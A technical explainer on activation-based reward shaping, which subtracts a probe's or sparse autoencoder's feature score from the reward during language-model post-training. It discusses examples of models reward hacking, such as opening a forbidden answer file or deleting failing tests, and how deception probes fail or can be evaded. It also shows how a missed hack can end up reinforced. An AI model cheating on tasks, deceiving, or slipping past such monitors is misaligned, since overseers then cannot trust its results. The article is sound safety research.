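# Activation-based reward shaping: penalising a model for learning specific internal features during training

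## What activation-based reward shaping is

Activation-based reward shaping is a technique for training language models. In ordinary reward-based training, each answer the model produces receives a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Activation-based reward shaping adds a score for how strongly an unwanted property, such as deception or flattery, shows up in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. The trainer subtracts this score from the reward, so an answer with a strong internal sign of the property receives a lower reward than a similar answer without it. The literature has no settled name for the technique, which is also called "feature-based rewards", "expression shaping" and plain "reward shaping".

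### Why the reward is not enough

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a small task that shows the problem. A model has to combine some numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target, but the target is always the lowest number in the interval, which a model can learn over many rounds. A second file contains the target, but the instructions forbid the model to open it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer on the first attempt, a little less (never below 0.8) for a correct answer after several attempts, and 0 for failure.

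A model that opens the file and a model that has learned the regularity both answer correctly on the first attempt and earn 1, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Before the model has learned the regularity, the reward favours opening the file, because that earns 1 while an honest run that needs four attempts earns 0.85.

In this toy task, a trainer could search the logs for the forbidden file and give zero reward to any run where it appears, but only because somebody knew the shortcut in advance. More generally, a training environment enforces the intended solution only to the extent that it rules out every unintended one, and few environments come close to that. Fel and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Internal features give the trainer a second way to specify what they want.

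### Activations, features and post-training

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation. A feature is a property that can be read from activations, such as the text being in bold type, the answer flattering the user, or the next command opening a forbidden file. A reader is a function that turns an activation into a score for one feature. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates the feature.

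A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training. They may give it examples to imitate, which is supervised fine-tuning, or they may use rewards. In reward-based training, the model is treated as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The trainer samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts the policy towards the ones with high rewards. Each sample is called a rollout and may include a series of actions, such as opening files. This kind of training rule is called a policy gradient. It uses only the final score of each rollout and doesn't require information about how the score would have changed if the rollout had been slightly different. The score can therefore come from almost any source: a program that checks an answer, a reward model (a second network trained to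 imitate human or AI judgements), or a reader.

Chasing reward alone can drag a policy far from the sensible text it started with, so developers usually charge a cost for moving away from the starting model. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A coefficient β sets its strength. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, whose team partly overlaps with that of Fel and colleagues, start from a known result about this set-up. If π₀ is the starting policy, x a prompt, y a response and r the reward, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL cost is

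π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

The ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. The formula also shows exactly why the forbidden file is a problem. Two responses with equal rewards receive equal factors, so the ideal trained model favours one over the other exactly as much as the starting model did.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same kind of optimum without sampling rollouts. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's serves as a reward. The model can also learn any feature that happens to be more common among the preferred responses. For example,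 if annotators like clear answers and clear answers often contain bold type, the model may learn to use bold type.

### The definition

Bhalla and colleagues write the method as a change to the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y).

Here r is the original reward for response y to prompt x, and s is the feature score, which is the reader's output for that response and is high when the unwanted feature is present. The penalty weight λ sets how much each unit of feature score lowers the reward, and r′ is the shaped reward that training uses. Changing the minus to a plus rewards the feature, which is useful when a developer wants to encourage it, as with a playful tone.

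Suppose two responses have the same original reward, but one scores one unit higher on the unwanted feature, and λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Using r′ in the formula for the ideal policy then lowers the odds of the higher-scoring response against the other by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. When the original rewards differ, the difference in penalties must exceed that gap to reverse the ranking. A run that opens the file has an original reward 0.15 higher than the honest four-attempt run, so with λ = 0.2 its feature score must be more than 0.75 higher for the honest run to have the higher r′.

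Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each property that the preference data or the grader favours, such as helpfulness, accuracy and perhaps flattery. A reader's score approximates the logarithm of a classifier's output for one such property, which is the form that property takes in the sum. Subtracting a flattery score therefore removes the flattery term and leaves the others unchanged, which they call "explaining away" the feature. The derivation makes the strong assumption that the properties are statistically independent. Agreeing with a user who is right is both accurate and agreeable, so a penalty on agreeableness will also reduce accuracy somewhat unless the reader can distinguish such agreement from agreeing with a user who is wrong.

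### How it differs from classical reward shaping

The phrase "reward shaping" is much older than language models. In reinforcement learning, it meant adding rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, and designers found out early that these rewards can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate this with a cyclist who loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a cyclist who goes back and forth forever collects more than one who finishes. This happened in a real experiment that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They rewarded a learning agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

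Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are free of this risk. Give every state of the task a number Φ, its potential, and for a move from state a to state b add

F(a, b) = γΦ(b) − Φ(a),

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the learner values later rewards less than earlier ones. On the bicycle, a step forward now earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3, so a circle brings nothing. The same holds in general because the added terms cancel along any path. If the end state has potential zero, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, and this is the same whatever the learner does. The total for every policy shifts by one constant and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition may change which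 policy is best, unless one knows more about the task.

Some recent work in this tradition uses readable features. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) estimate how good a state is from a weighted set of its features and use the estimate as the potential. In a simulated taxi game, their agent learned more stably than a standard baseline, and the weights showed that having the passenger on board was a subgoal. The features describe the game, and the shaping is used only to speed up learning.

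The activation penalty, unlike potential-based shaping, is meant to change which policies are optimal. A potential-based term adds the same total to every rollout from the same prompt, so if opening the file is one of the best policies under the original reward, it remains one. The penalty λs only works if it differs between the honest rollout and the cheating one. Using it therefore means deliberately giving up the guarantee of Ng and colleagues, and Bhalla and colleagues say explicitly that the correction changes the optimal solution.

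The drawback is that the new optimum maximises r − λs, which is an improvement only to the extent that s measures what the trainer cares about. A policy that keeps opening the file while the reader's score stays low does as well under r′ as an honest one. The bicycle riding in circles is the same kind of failure, because the reward was for a stand-in and the policy satisfied only that.

### Earlier work

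The idea of correcting a model through something other than its answers predates language-model post-training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, started from classifiers that reach correct answers on bad grounds. One of their examples is a hospital model which had learned that asthma lowers the risk for pneumonia patients. In the data it did, because hospitals gave patients with asthma better care. Their remedy was to have a person mark the parts of each input that ought not to matter, and to add a penalty to the training loss:

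λ₁ Σ ( A · ∂ log ŷ / ∂x )².

The derivative measures how much the model's prediction ŷ would change if the input x changed slightly. The mask A is 1 on the parts of the input that a person has ruled out and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty grows when the prediction is sensitive to those parts. The test used a standard set of handwritten digits, with a small grey square added to a corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test. With the penalty applied to the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on images without squares.

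Masks over inputs work poorly when single inputs mean nothing by themselves, as Ross and colleagues acknowledged. Nobody can mark the pixels that make an image "look like a hospital scan", or the words that make a reply sycophantic. Later work on image classifiers moved the penalty inside the network. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) uses concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that separate images with some concept from images without it. It penalises gradients in that activation space so that a trained classifier unlearns a bias. A person has to supply examples of the concept but doesn't have to mark where it appears. Readers for language models use the same kind of direction.

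Both of these penalties act on what a decision depends on. Fel and colleagues call this reliance and distinguish it from expression, which is whether the feature is present in the model's outputs or activations. A program that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender internally without using it to reach a result, in which case it expresses the feature but does not rely on it. The subtraction r − λs penalises expression, since it lowers the reward of responses in which the reader detects the feature, whether or not the response depends on it.

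A separate line of work tried to remove information from a model's activations. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets to perform tasks such as judging sentiment, and tried to keep the author's race, gender or age out of the inner representation. They trained an adversary to predict the attribute from the representation, and passed the adversary's gradient, with its sign reversed, to the rest of the network. This trained the rest of the network to make the adversary's predictions worse while still doing its own task.

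This appeared to work, because the adversary's accuracy for sentiment and race fell to 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same representations, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets that the network had not seen in training, a new classifier reached 59.7%, compared with 64.5% without adversarial training. The method had therefore removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's low accuracy suggested, and the network had learned to defeat one particular adversary. Any method that trains a network against a classifier could have the same problem, so a low score from that classifier is not enough to establish that the feature is gone.

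### Preventing, erasing and suppressing a feature

Activation-based reward shaping usually aims to stop a round of training from teaching a feature that the data or the reward would otherwise teach. This is a more modest aim than Elazar and Goldberg's, which was to erase information. The natural comparison is with the same model before that training, or with a model given the same training without the unwanted feature. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter model to teach it artificial traits, such as overconfidence or a habit of bringing goblins into its answers. They then tested whether a correction could return each trait to its level in a model trained on clean data.

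The researchers tested four corrections. Reward shaping subtracts a score from the reward, and is the only one that leaves the training examples, prompts and activations unchanged. Data filtering removes the training material that carries the trait. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the trait. Because the prompt already elicits the trait, training does less to make it a general habit, and the developer removes the instruction afterwards. Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training, with a similar effect. All four reduced the traits, although filtering single tokens was less effective against diffuse traits such as formality.

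In most cases, the penalty prevents a small tendency from growing into a large one. Reward-based training strengthens behaviour that already appears in some rollouts, so if a model never opens the forbidden file, the reward can't strengthen that behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues had to introduce their traits through supervised fine-tuning first, because some were absent from the ordinary model and preference training could hardly have produced them from nothing.

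Erasing a feature is a stronger demand than preventing a behaviour, and often an undesirable one. As Fel and colleagues point out, a model that refuses to help with a poison relies on recognising the request as harmful, even though its answer contains nothing harmful. Erasing every trace of harmfulness from the activations would remove the basis for the refusal and leave a monitor unable to detect harmfulness from them. Showing that a feature has been erased requires training new classifiers on the finished model, as in Elazar and Goldberg's test, while showing that a behaviour has been prevented requires counting how often it occurs.

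To suppress a feature at run time, an operator finds its direction and subtracts it from the activations each time the model produces text. This involves no training, so the weights stay the same and the behaviour can come back as soon as the operator stops. Run-time suppression is easy to confuse with steering during training because both can use the same direction, but with opposite signs. An operator steers a finished model away from flattery to get less of it, whereas to keep a model from learning flattery, a trainer steers it towards flattery during training and then removes the steering.

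## How a feature is read from a model's activations

To build a reader, a trainer collects examples with and without the feature, chooses a layer, and fits the reader to the activations there. The trainer then reduces the reader's per-token scores to one number per response and standardises that number. Each choice affects what the feature score measures, and therefore what training discourages.

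### Collecting examples

For the forbidden file, Fel and colleagues ran the model on the number task before any reward-based training. They recorded its activations at the token that opens each tool call (a command to read a file, for example). They used prohibited calls as positive examples and permitted calls as negative ones.

Labels need more care when a model can attempt the behaviour and fail. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 rollouts of an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on programming problems. In some rollouts the model cheats, for example by deleting a test that its program fails. The researchers labelled each rollout for whether the model attempted a shortcut, and separately for whether the shortcut fooled the grader. They measured activation readers by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative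 one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. On problems where the model could edit the tests, readers trained on attempts recognised attempts with an AUROC of at least 0.96, while readers trained on successes scored only 0.13 to 0.65 on the same task. Most shortcuts had failed, so the success labels grouped most cheating with honest work. A penalty based on a reader with an AUROC below 0.5 would fall more heavily on honest rollouts than on cheating ones.

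The two sets of examples should also differ only in the feature. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, and every other pairing of the three subjects gave the same result. But the lies followed a template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognise it.

If the model rarely shows the feature, researchers have to elicit it or write the examples themselves. When the tests were read-only, Jiang and colleagues' first prompt produced no cheating in 160 rollouts, so they wrote another that explicitly allowed hard-coded answers. They then tested the resulting readers, unchanged, on 4,000 new rollouts without that permission. The model cheated in only 37 of them, and the readers separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, though 37 cases are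 too few for a precise estimate.

The alternative is to use synthetic examples, usually written by another language model. These are available before the model has misbehaved, but the model's own rollouts produce the kind of activations that the reader will process in training. Fel and colleagues tried both for the forbidden file. They built their second reader from synthetic solutions to ordinary software tasks, some correct and some cheating. It also used a different formula from the first, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the data.

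The number of synthetic examples a probe needs depends on the feature. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. With 80 examples, probes for the first two were within a few hundredths of their best AUROC, while probes for instruction-following needed 350 or more. Within a single kind of conversation, all three features were about equally easy to learn, and a median of 7 to 11 examples gave half of the possible improvement. Instruction-following needed more examples because a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked less well on the others, with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for high-stakes situations.

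On real conversations those two figures fell to 0.87 and 0.59, so a trainer who tests a reader only on further synthetic text will probably overrate it. Checkervarty also cites a finding by Kirch and colleagues that how examples are generated matters most for behaviours defined by intent rather than by the surface of the text. Deception and much reward hacking are behaviours of this kind.

### Choosing a layer

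Early layers mostly represent the words themselves, and more abstract properties tend to become readable in later layers. Researchers usually choose which layer to read by trial. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used 24 labelled rollouts of a 27-billion-parameter model to build a reader at every fourth layer from 3 to 63. They then used separate rollouts to test how well each reader distinguished cheating from refusing to cheat, and chose layer 35. Jiang and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by adding up readers from 22 of their model's 36 layers.

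The best layer can also differ between varieties of one feature. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares lies that fabricate, exaggerate or omit. Omissions were on average the easiest of the three to detect a fifth of the way through the model, but the pattern was different two thirds of the way through.

### Fitting the reader

Write z for the activation at one token. A linear probe computes

s = w · z + b,

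where w · z is the sum of the numbers in z, weighted by w. The usual fitting method is logistic regression. It converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b until the labelled examples receive probabilities close to their labels. The probe needs labelled examples of both kinds, and it will use anything that separates them. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a few hundred examples leave many directions that separate the training data perfectly, and some of these reflect an accident of the data, such as a template.

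A difference of means requires only two averages. If μ₊ is the average activation with the feature and μ₋ the average without it, then

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ and s = v · z.

The division gives v length 1. This method works with few examples, but v also includes any other average difference between the two groups. Meek and colleagues had this problem when they compared sentences in which the model planned to cheat with the rest of the same rollout. Such sentences tend to come just before a tool call, when the model is settling on a course of action, so the direction partly indicated that a decision was near. A second direction, from sentences in which the model declined to cheat, had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the first (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Subtracting the second from the first, after scaling both to length 1, cancelled the part they shared.

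A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, called latents, of which only a few may be active at once. For latent j it computes

aⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · z + bⱼ), with z ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ + c.

The encoder row eⱼ determines the latent's activation aⱼ, which is the feature score. The decoder atom dⱼ is the direction the latent adds when the SAE reconstructs z. Fitting an SAE requires a very large number of activations but no labels. Someone then has to find a latent that matches the unwanted feature, and there may be none, or several that each cover part of it. When two features often occur together, the encoder row for one can also point partly away from the other, so the latent may stay at zero even when its feature is present.

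### From token scores to one number

A reader gives a score sₜ for each of the T tokens in a response, and these scores must be combined into a single number for the reward. The main options are the mean, (1/T) Σ sₜ, the maximum, max sₜ, and a discounted sum, Σ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(sₜ). In the discounted sum, ρ maps each score to a non-negative penalty, and γ is at most 1, with values below 1 giving later tokens less weight.

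Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the reader assigns a score of 10 to the five tokens that open the forbidden file and 0 to all the others. The mean score is 0.05 and the maximum is 10. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is about 49 if the five tokens come first, but only 0.3 if they start at token 500. With γ = 1, position no longer matters, but small scores add up over a long response, so the penalty discourages length as well as cheating.

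The mean has the opposite weakness, because padding dilutes it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes used at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. After training on short prompts, a linear probe with mean scores missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts, some of them close to a million tokens. Taking the maximum of a moving average instead reduced the misses to 1.7%, but it raised the share of ordinary long prompts flagged from 0.5% to 13.6%, and the share of harmless multi-turn conversations about security flagged from 8% to 75%. A maximum over so many tokens picks out whichever one happens to score highest by chance. A learned weighted average within ten-token windows, followed by the maximum, missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. These rates depend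 on a threshold, which a reward penalty doesn't need, but dilution and chance peaks would distort a penalty in the same way.

The choice of how to combine token scores matters less in short responses. Jiang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.974 for the mean token score and 0.987 for the mean of the eight highest, with at most 600 tokens per turn. Meek and colleagues noticed that scores fluctuate just before the model cheats, and suggest that the peak may predict cheating better than the average. Fel and colleagues used the maximum score for the forbidden file.

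The result still has no natural unit, since doubling the length of v doubles every score. For rollout i with maximum Mᵢ, Fel and colleagues therefore used

sᵢ = (Mᵢ − mean of M) / standard deviation of M,

with both statistics taken over a group of 32 rollouts. If four of them open the file and reach 6 while the rest reach 2, the four receive 2.6 and the others −0.4. If none opens the file, the formula still stretches whatever small differences exist until their standard deviation is 1, so noise can bring a full-sized penalty. A fixed mean and standard deviation from the reader's training data, which Jiang and colleagues used when they combined several readers, would avoid this. The drawback is that a fixed scale can stop fitting as the policy's activations change.

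### Why a good detector can be a poor target

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. On average, z₁ is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and z₂ is 0 in both cases. Both numbers also contain noise unrelated to the feature, which is normally distributed with variance 1 in each number and a correlation of 0.9 between them.

Only z₁ changes with the feature, so the difference of means is v = (1, 0). Guessing the feature from the sign of z₁ is right 84% of the time. The best linear probe points along B⁻¹v, where B is the noise covariance matrix, so w = (1, −0.9) up to scale. This probe subtracts 0.9 z₂ from z₁. By itself z₂ carries no information about the feature, but it shares most of its noise with z₁, so the subtraction cancels noise and raises accuracy to 99%.

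Suppose a later part of the model bases a decision on the score u · z, and the trainer wants this decision not to depend on the feature. Because the feature moves activations along v, the correct requirement is u · v = 0, which forces the first weight in u to be zero. If the trainer instead penalises the probe's direction, w, the requirement is u · w = 0, which u = (0.9, 1) satisfies. The penalty is then zero, but the decision score still moves by 1.8 whenever the feature appears.

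Fel and colleagues take their terms for the two directions, "pattern" and "filter", from neuroimaging. The pattern is the direction in which activations move when the feature changes, and the difference of means estimates it if the examples are balanced in other respects. The filter is the direction that best detects the feature, and a linear probe approximates it. The two coincide only if the activations vary equally in every direction. In an SAE, the encoder row is a filter, so Fel and colleagues recommend it for detection. They recommend the decoder atom, which is a pattern, for penalties.

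The researchers tested the distinction on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their version, every waterbird in the training set appeared on water and every landbird on land, so a classifier could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained a classifier on its activations, with a penalty on how much the output depended on the background direction. The worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, was about 90% when the penalised direction was a difference of means and about 80% when it came from a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced images.

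To see what lies between and beyond these two, they searched for the direction that maximises

R² · Vᵃ,

where R² is the squared correlation between the feature and the activation's position along the direction, V is the variance of the activations along it, and a sets how much variance counts. Setting a = 0 gives a least-squares probe, a = 1 gives exactly the difference of means, and a very large a gives the direction of greatest variance, whatever the feature. In the two-number example, R² is 0.50 and V is 2.0 for the difference of means, against 0.84 and 0.66 for the probe. On Waterbirds, a = 0 did worst, with 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy levelled off for a between 1 and 2 and then fell. The likely reason is that a pure detector favours quiet directions, in which little else varies, while the classifier draws on the directions with large variance, and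 the penalty misses those.

This evidence concerns a penalty on reliance in an image classifier. A score that enters the reward only as a fixed number just needs to rank rollouts correctly, and in theory the probe does that better than the difference of means. But its advantage depends on the noise staying the same. If the correlation in the example fell from 0.9 to zero, the probe's accuracy would drop from 99% to 77%, while the difference of means would stay at 84%. Training does change a policy's activations, so there is some reason to prefer the difference of means even for this kind of score.

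### How accurate current readers are

Readers detect reward hacking in code with high accuracy. Jiang and colleagues' best reader that used only the activations computed while the model wrote its answer had an AUROC of 0.987 on unseen problems. Combining it with other such readers and simple features of the final files raised this to 0.997. A reader that used activations from a second pass over the finished files reached 0.998. When Jiang and colleagues removed the phrase "by any means necessary" from the prompt but still let the model edit the tests, the model cheated in 19.5% of rollouts. At a threshold that had flagged 1% of non-cheating rollouts in the main test, the same readers flagged 1.5 to 3.0% of the new non-cheating rollouts and caught 76 to 96% of the cheating ones. This is a mild test of unfamiliar data, because the new rollouts came from the same model and type of task.

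Deception probes have had harder tests, with much less consistent results. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had a perfect AUROC on data like their training data. On two unfamiliar datasets combined, the best probe reached 0.722. Scores were as high as 0.992 on one of these datasets, but no higher than 0.706 on the other. A plausible reason is that in the training data and the easier dataset, honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in their instructions, while in the harder dataset the deception was in the answer itself. Model size may matter too, since a probe by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reached 0.964 on the harder dataset with a 70-billion-parameter model.

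More varied training data can make probes more reliable. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became unreliable when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98 on styles that were not in the training data. Training on several types of lie helps less reliably, and in *Beyond Liars' Bench* it sometimes seemed to make the signal less clear. Checkervarty's results suggest that the two cases differ because a linear probe has only one direction, so it can cover several kinds of example only if they share that direction.

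*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested training prompts that described particular kinds of deception. On each of ten datasets, the best such prompt improved on a more general one. The largest gain was on a set of lies told under pressure, where the AUROC rose from 0.374, worse than chance, to 0.697. The best prompt was chosen separately for each dataset, so the comparison applies to a trainer who knows in advance what kind of deception to expect. Even then, 0.697 is weak for a penalty, since a probe given one honest and one deceptive answer would rate the honest one as more deceptive about three times in ten.

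Deliberately disguised requests are even harder to detect. The windowed probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short, plainly worded requests for cyberattacks, but 42.5% of such requests when another model had rewritten them as stories.

### When nobody has named the feature

All these readers require someone to know what to look for. Fel and colleagues also tried having a language model decide this, for a classifier trained to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on the image, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. To make this problem as severe as possible, the researchers used 1,152 training images, half showing both the disease and a drain and half showing neither.

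Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on the activations of an image model for X-rays and kept the 120 latents that best separated diseased from healthy images. Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, then described what each latent highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10 under two prompts. The first prompt was for scoring whether the latent marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. The second was broader and covered anything other than evidence of the disease. Under the broader prompt, 38 latents scored 8 or higher. Some of these marked chest drains, but others marked heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image, or image borders.

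The researchers used the selected latents only to sort images. Within each group, diseased and healthy, they took the 40% of images that activated these latents most and the 40% that activated them least, and formed 240 pairs. The average difference within the pairs gave a first direction, and the main ways the differences varied gave further ones. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains run at different angles and on different sides, or because the latents captured several shortcuts.

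Without a penalty, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%, and several penalties built from the language model's choices matched or exceeded that. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

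The method also still relied on some human labelling. The researchers sorted 600 images from a pool balanced for drains and tuned the penalties on validation data that recorded which patients had a drain, although they used no drain labels to find the directions. A trainer who did not know that drains were the problem would have neither the balanced pool nor the validation labels. The X-ray task was also the only one in which Fel and colleagues had a language model identify the unwanted feature.

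## How the score is subtracted from the reward

A reader reduces each response to a single score s, which is multiplied by a weight λ and subtracted from the reward: r′ = r − λs. How much this changes the trained model depends on λ and s, as well as the KL coefficient β, the starting model's probabilities, and the scores of competing responses.

### The effect on the ideal policy

For a single prompt, the goal of training with a KL penalty is the policy π that maximises

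J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where both sums run over all possible responses y. Define a distribution q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and q are identical, so the best policy is q. The formula for q is the same as the formula for π\* in the first section.

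Now replace r with r − λs and compare two responses to the same prompt. Z cancels, which leaves

π′(y₁) / π′(y₂) = [ π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) ] · exp( −λ(s₁ − s₂) / β ),

where π′ is the ideal policy with the penalty and π\* the one without it. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If a reader reacts to the topic of the prompt and adds the same amount to every response, the penalty has no effect. The formula also contains λ only as the ratio λ/β, so halving the KL coefficient has the same effect on the penalty as doubling its weight.

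Suppose the starting model cheats by opening the forbidden file in 10% of rollouts, solves the task honestly in 0.1% and fails in the rest. Cheating and honest success both earn 1, failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. Without a penalty, the ideal policy cheats 99% of the time. If cheating rollouts get a score of +1, all others get −1, and λ is 0.4, the odds of cheating against honest success fall by a factor of exp(8), or about 3,000. The ideal policy then succeeds honestly in 93% of rollouts, fails in 4% and cheats in 3%.

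Actual training may stop far short of this, because it can only strengthen behaviour that it samples. If 0.1% of rollouts are honest solutions, about 3% of 32-rollout groups will contain one.

The size of λ determines whether the subtraction neutralises a feature or punishes it. Suppose the score s were exactly log c, where c is the classifier's output for the unwanted property in the sum of terms that Bhalla and colleagues use. The penalty would then change the exponent of c in the ideal policy from 1/β to (1 − λ)/β. At λ = 1 the exponent is zero, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages the feature. With a smaller λ some of the incentive remains, and with a larger one the ideal policy shows the feature less than the starting model did. A trainer doesn't know how strongly the reward encourages the property or how closely the score tracks log c, and so must find the neutral value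 by trial.

All this assumes that the properties contribute independently. Suppose the reward is r = h + u, where h is a quality the trainer wants and u is one they don't, but the reader responds to both, so that s = u + ρh. Then

r − λs = (1 − λρ) h + (1 − λ) u.

With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the unwanted term disappears and the wanted quality loses 30% of its weight. Bhalla and colleagues saw this kind of spillover in practice when they penalised one formatting style and others declined too.

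### Four rollouts

Group-based policy gradients compare each rollout with others for the same prompt. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely. The table gives an invented example, using a penalty weight of 0.4, with two hacks, an honest solution that took more than one attempt, and a failure.

| Rollout | Reward | Feature score | Shaped reward | Advantage before | Advantage after |
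|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hack | 1.0 | +1 | 0.6 | +0.275 | −0.125 |
| Second hack | 1.0 | +1 | 0.6 | +0.275 | −0.125 |
| Honest solution | 0.9 | −1 | 1.3 | +0.175 | +0.575 |
| Failure | 0.0 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.725 | −0.325 |

The group's average reward is 0.725 both before and after shaping because the scores add up to zero. Before shaping, training strengthens all three successful rollouts, and it strengthens the hacks most. After shaping, it strengthens only the honest one. The failed rollout still has a lower reward than either hack, but the gap is smaller.

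If the reader misses the second hack and gives it a score of −1, its shaped reward is 1.4, the highest in the group. The average rises to 0.925, and the advantages become −0.325 for the first hack, +0.475 for the second, +0.375 for the honest solution and −0.525 for the failure. The missed hack is therefore reinforced more strongly than it was without any penalty, when its advantage was 0.275.

A larger λ makes this worse because the missed hack's advantage is 0.275 + 0.5λ. The missed hack and the honest solution have the same score, so the hack's reward stays 0.1 higher at any λ. If the reader consistently misses one kind of hack, training will suppress the other kinds and reinforce that one.

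### Preference pairs

DPO has no explicit reward from which to subtract a score, only a comparison between a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

Δ = log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ).

The ordinary loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). In their experiments on refusals, Bhalla and colleagues added the difference between the two feature scores as an offset:

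loss = −log σ( βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻) ).

The plus sign looks wrong for a penalty, but it has the right effect. If the annotators' preferences correspond to a reward difference of r⁺ − r⁻, the loss is lowest on average when the whole expression inside σ equals that difference. This means

βΔ = (r⁺ − r⁻) − λ(s⁺ − s⁻),

so the model learns the difference in the shaped reward r − λs.

The size of the updates shows the same effect. Each pair's update is scaled by σ(−βΔ − λ(s⁺ − s⁻)), which is 0.5 at the start of ordinary DPO, when Δ is zero. With λ = 1, a pair whose preferred response scores two units higher on the unwanted feature starts at 0.12, because the offset already accounts for much of the preference. A pair whose preferred response scores two units lower starts at 0.88. Pairs with equal scores are unaffected. Park and colleagues had used a similar correction in 2024, with length as the feature,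 to stop preference training from making responses longer.

Because the responses in a preference dataset are fixed, Bhalla and colleagues could compute every score once, from the starting model, and store the results before training began. This takes little compute and removes one of the dangers in the four-rollout example. A reader's mistake still gives a pair the wrong offset, but the policy doesn't generate new responses that could exploit the mistake. However, the correction covers only the behaviour in the dataset.

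The offset can also apply to only some prompts. To make a model more poetic only in creative writing, Bhalla and colleagues rewarded a poetic tone in about 6,400 pairs, or 2.4% of the data, and set the offset to zero for the rest. The model's creative writing became more metaphorical, and its other answers hardly changed.

### Setting the penalty weight

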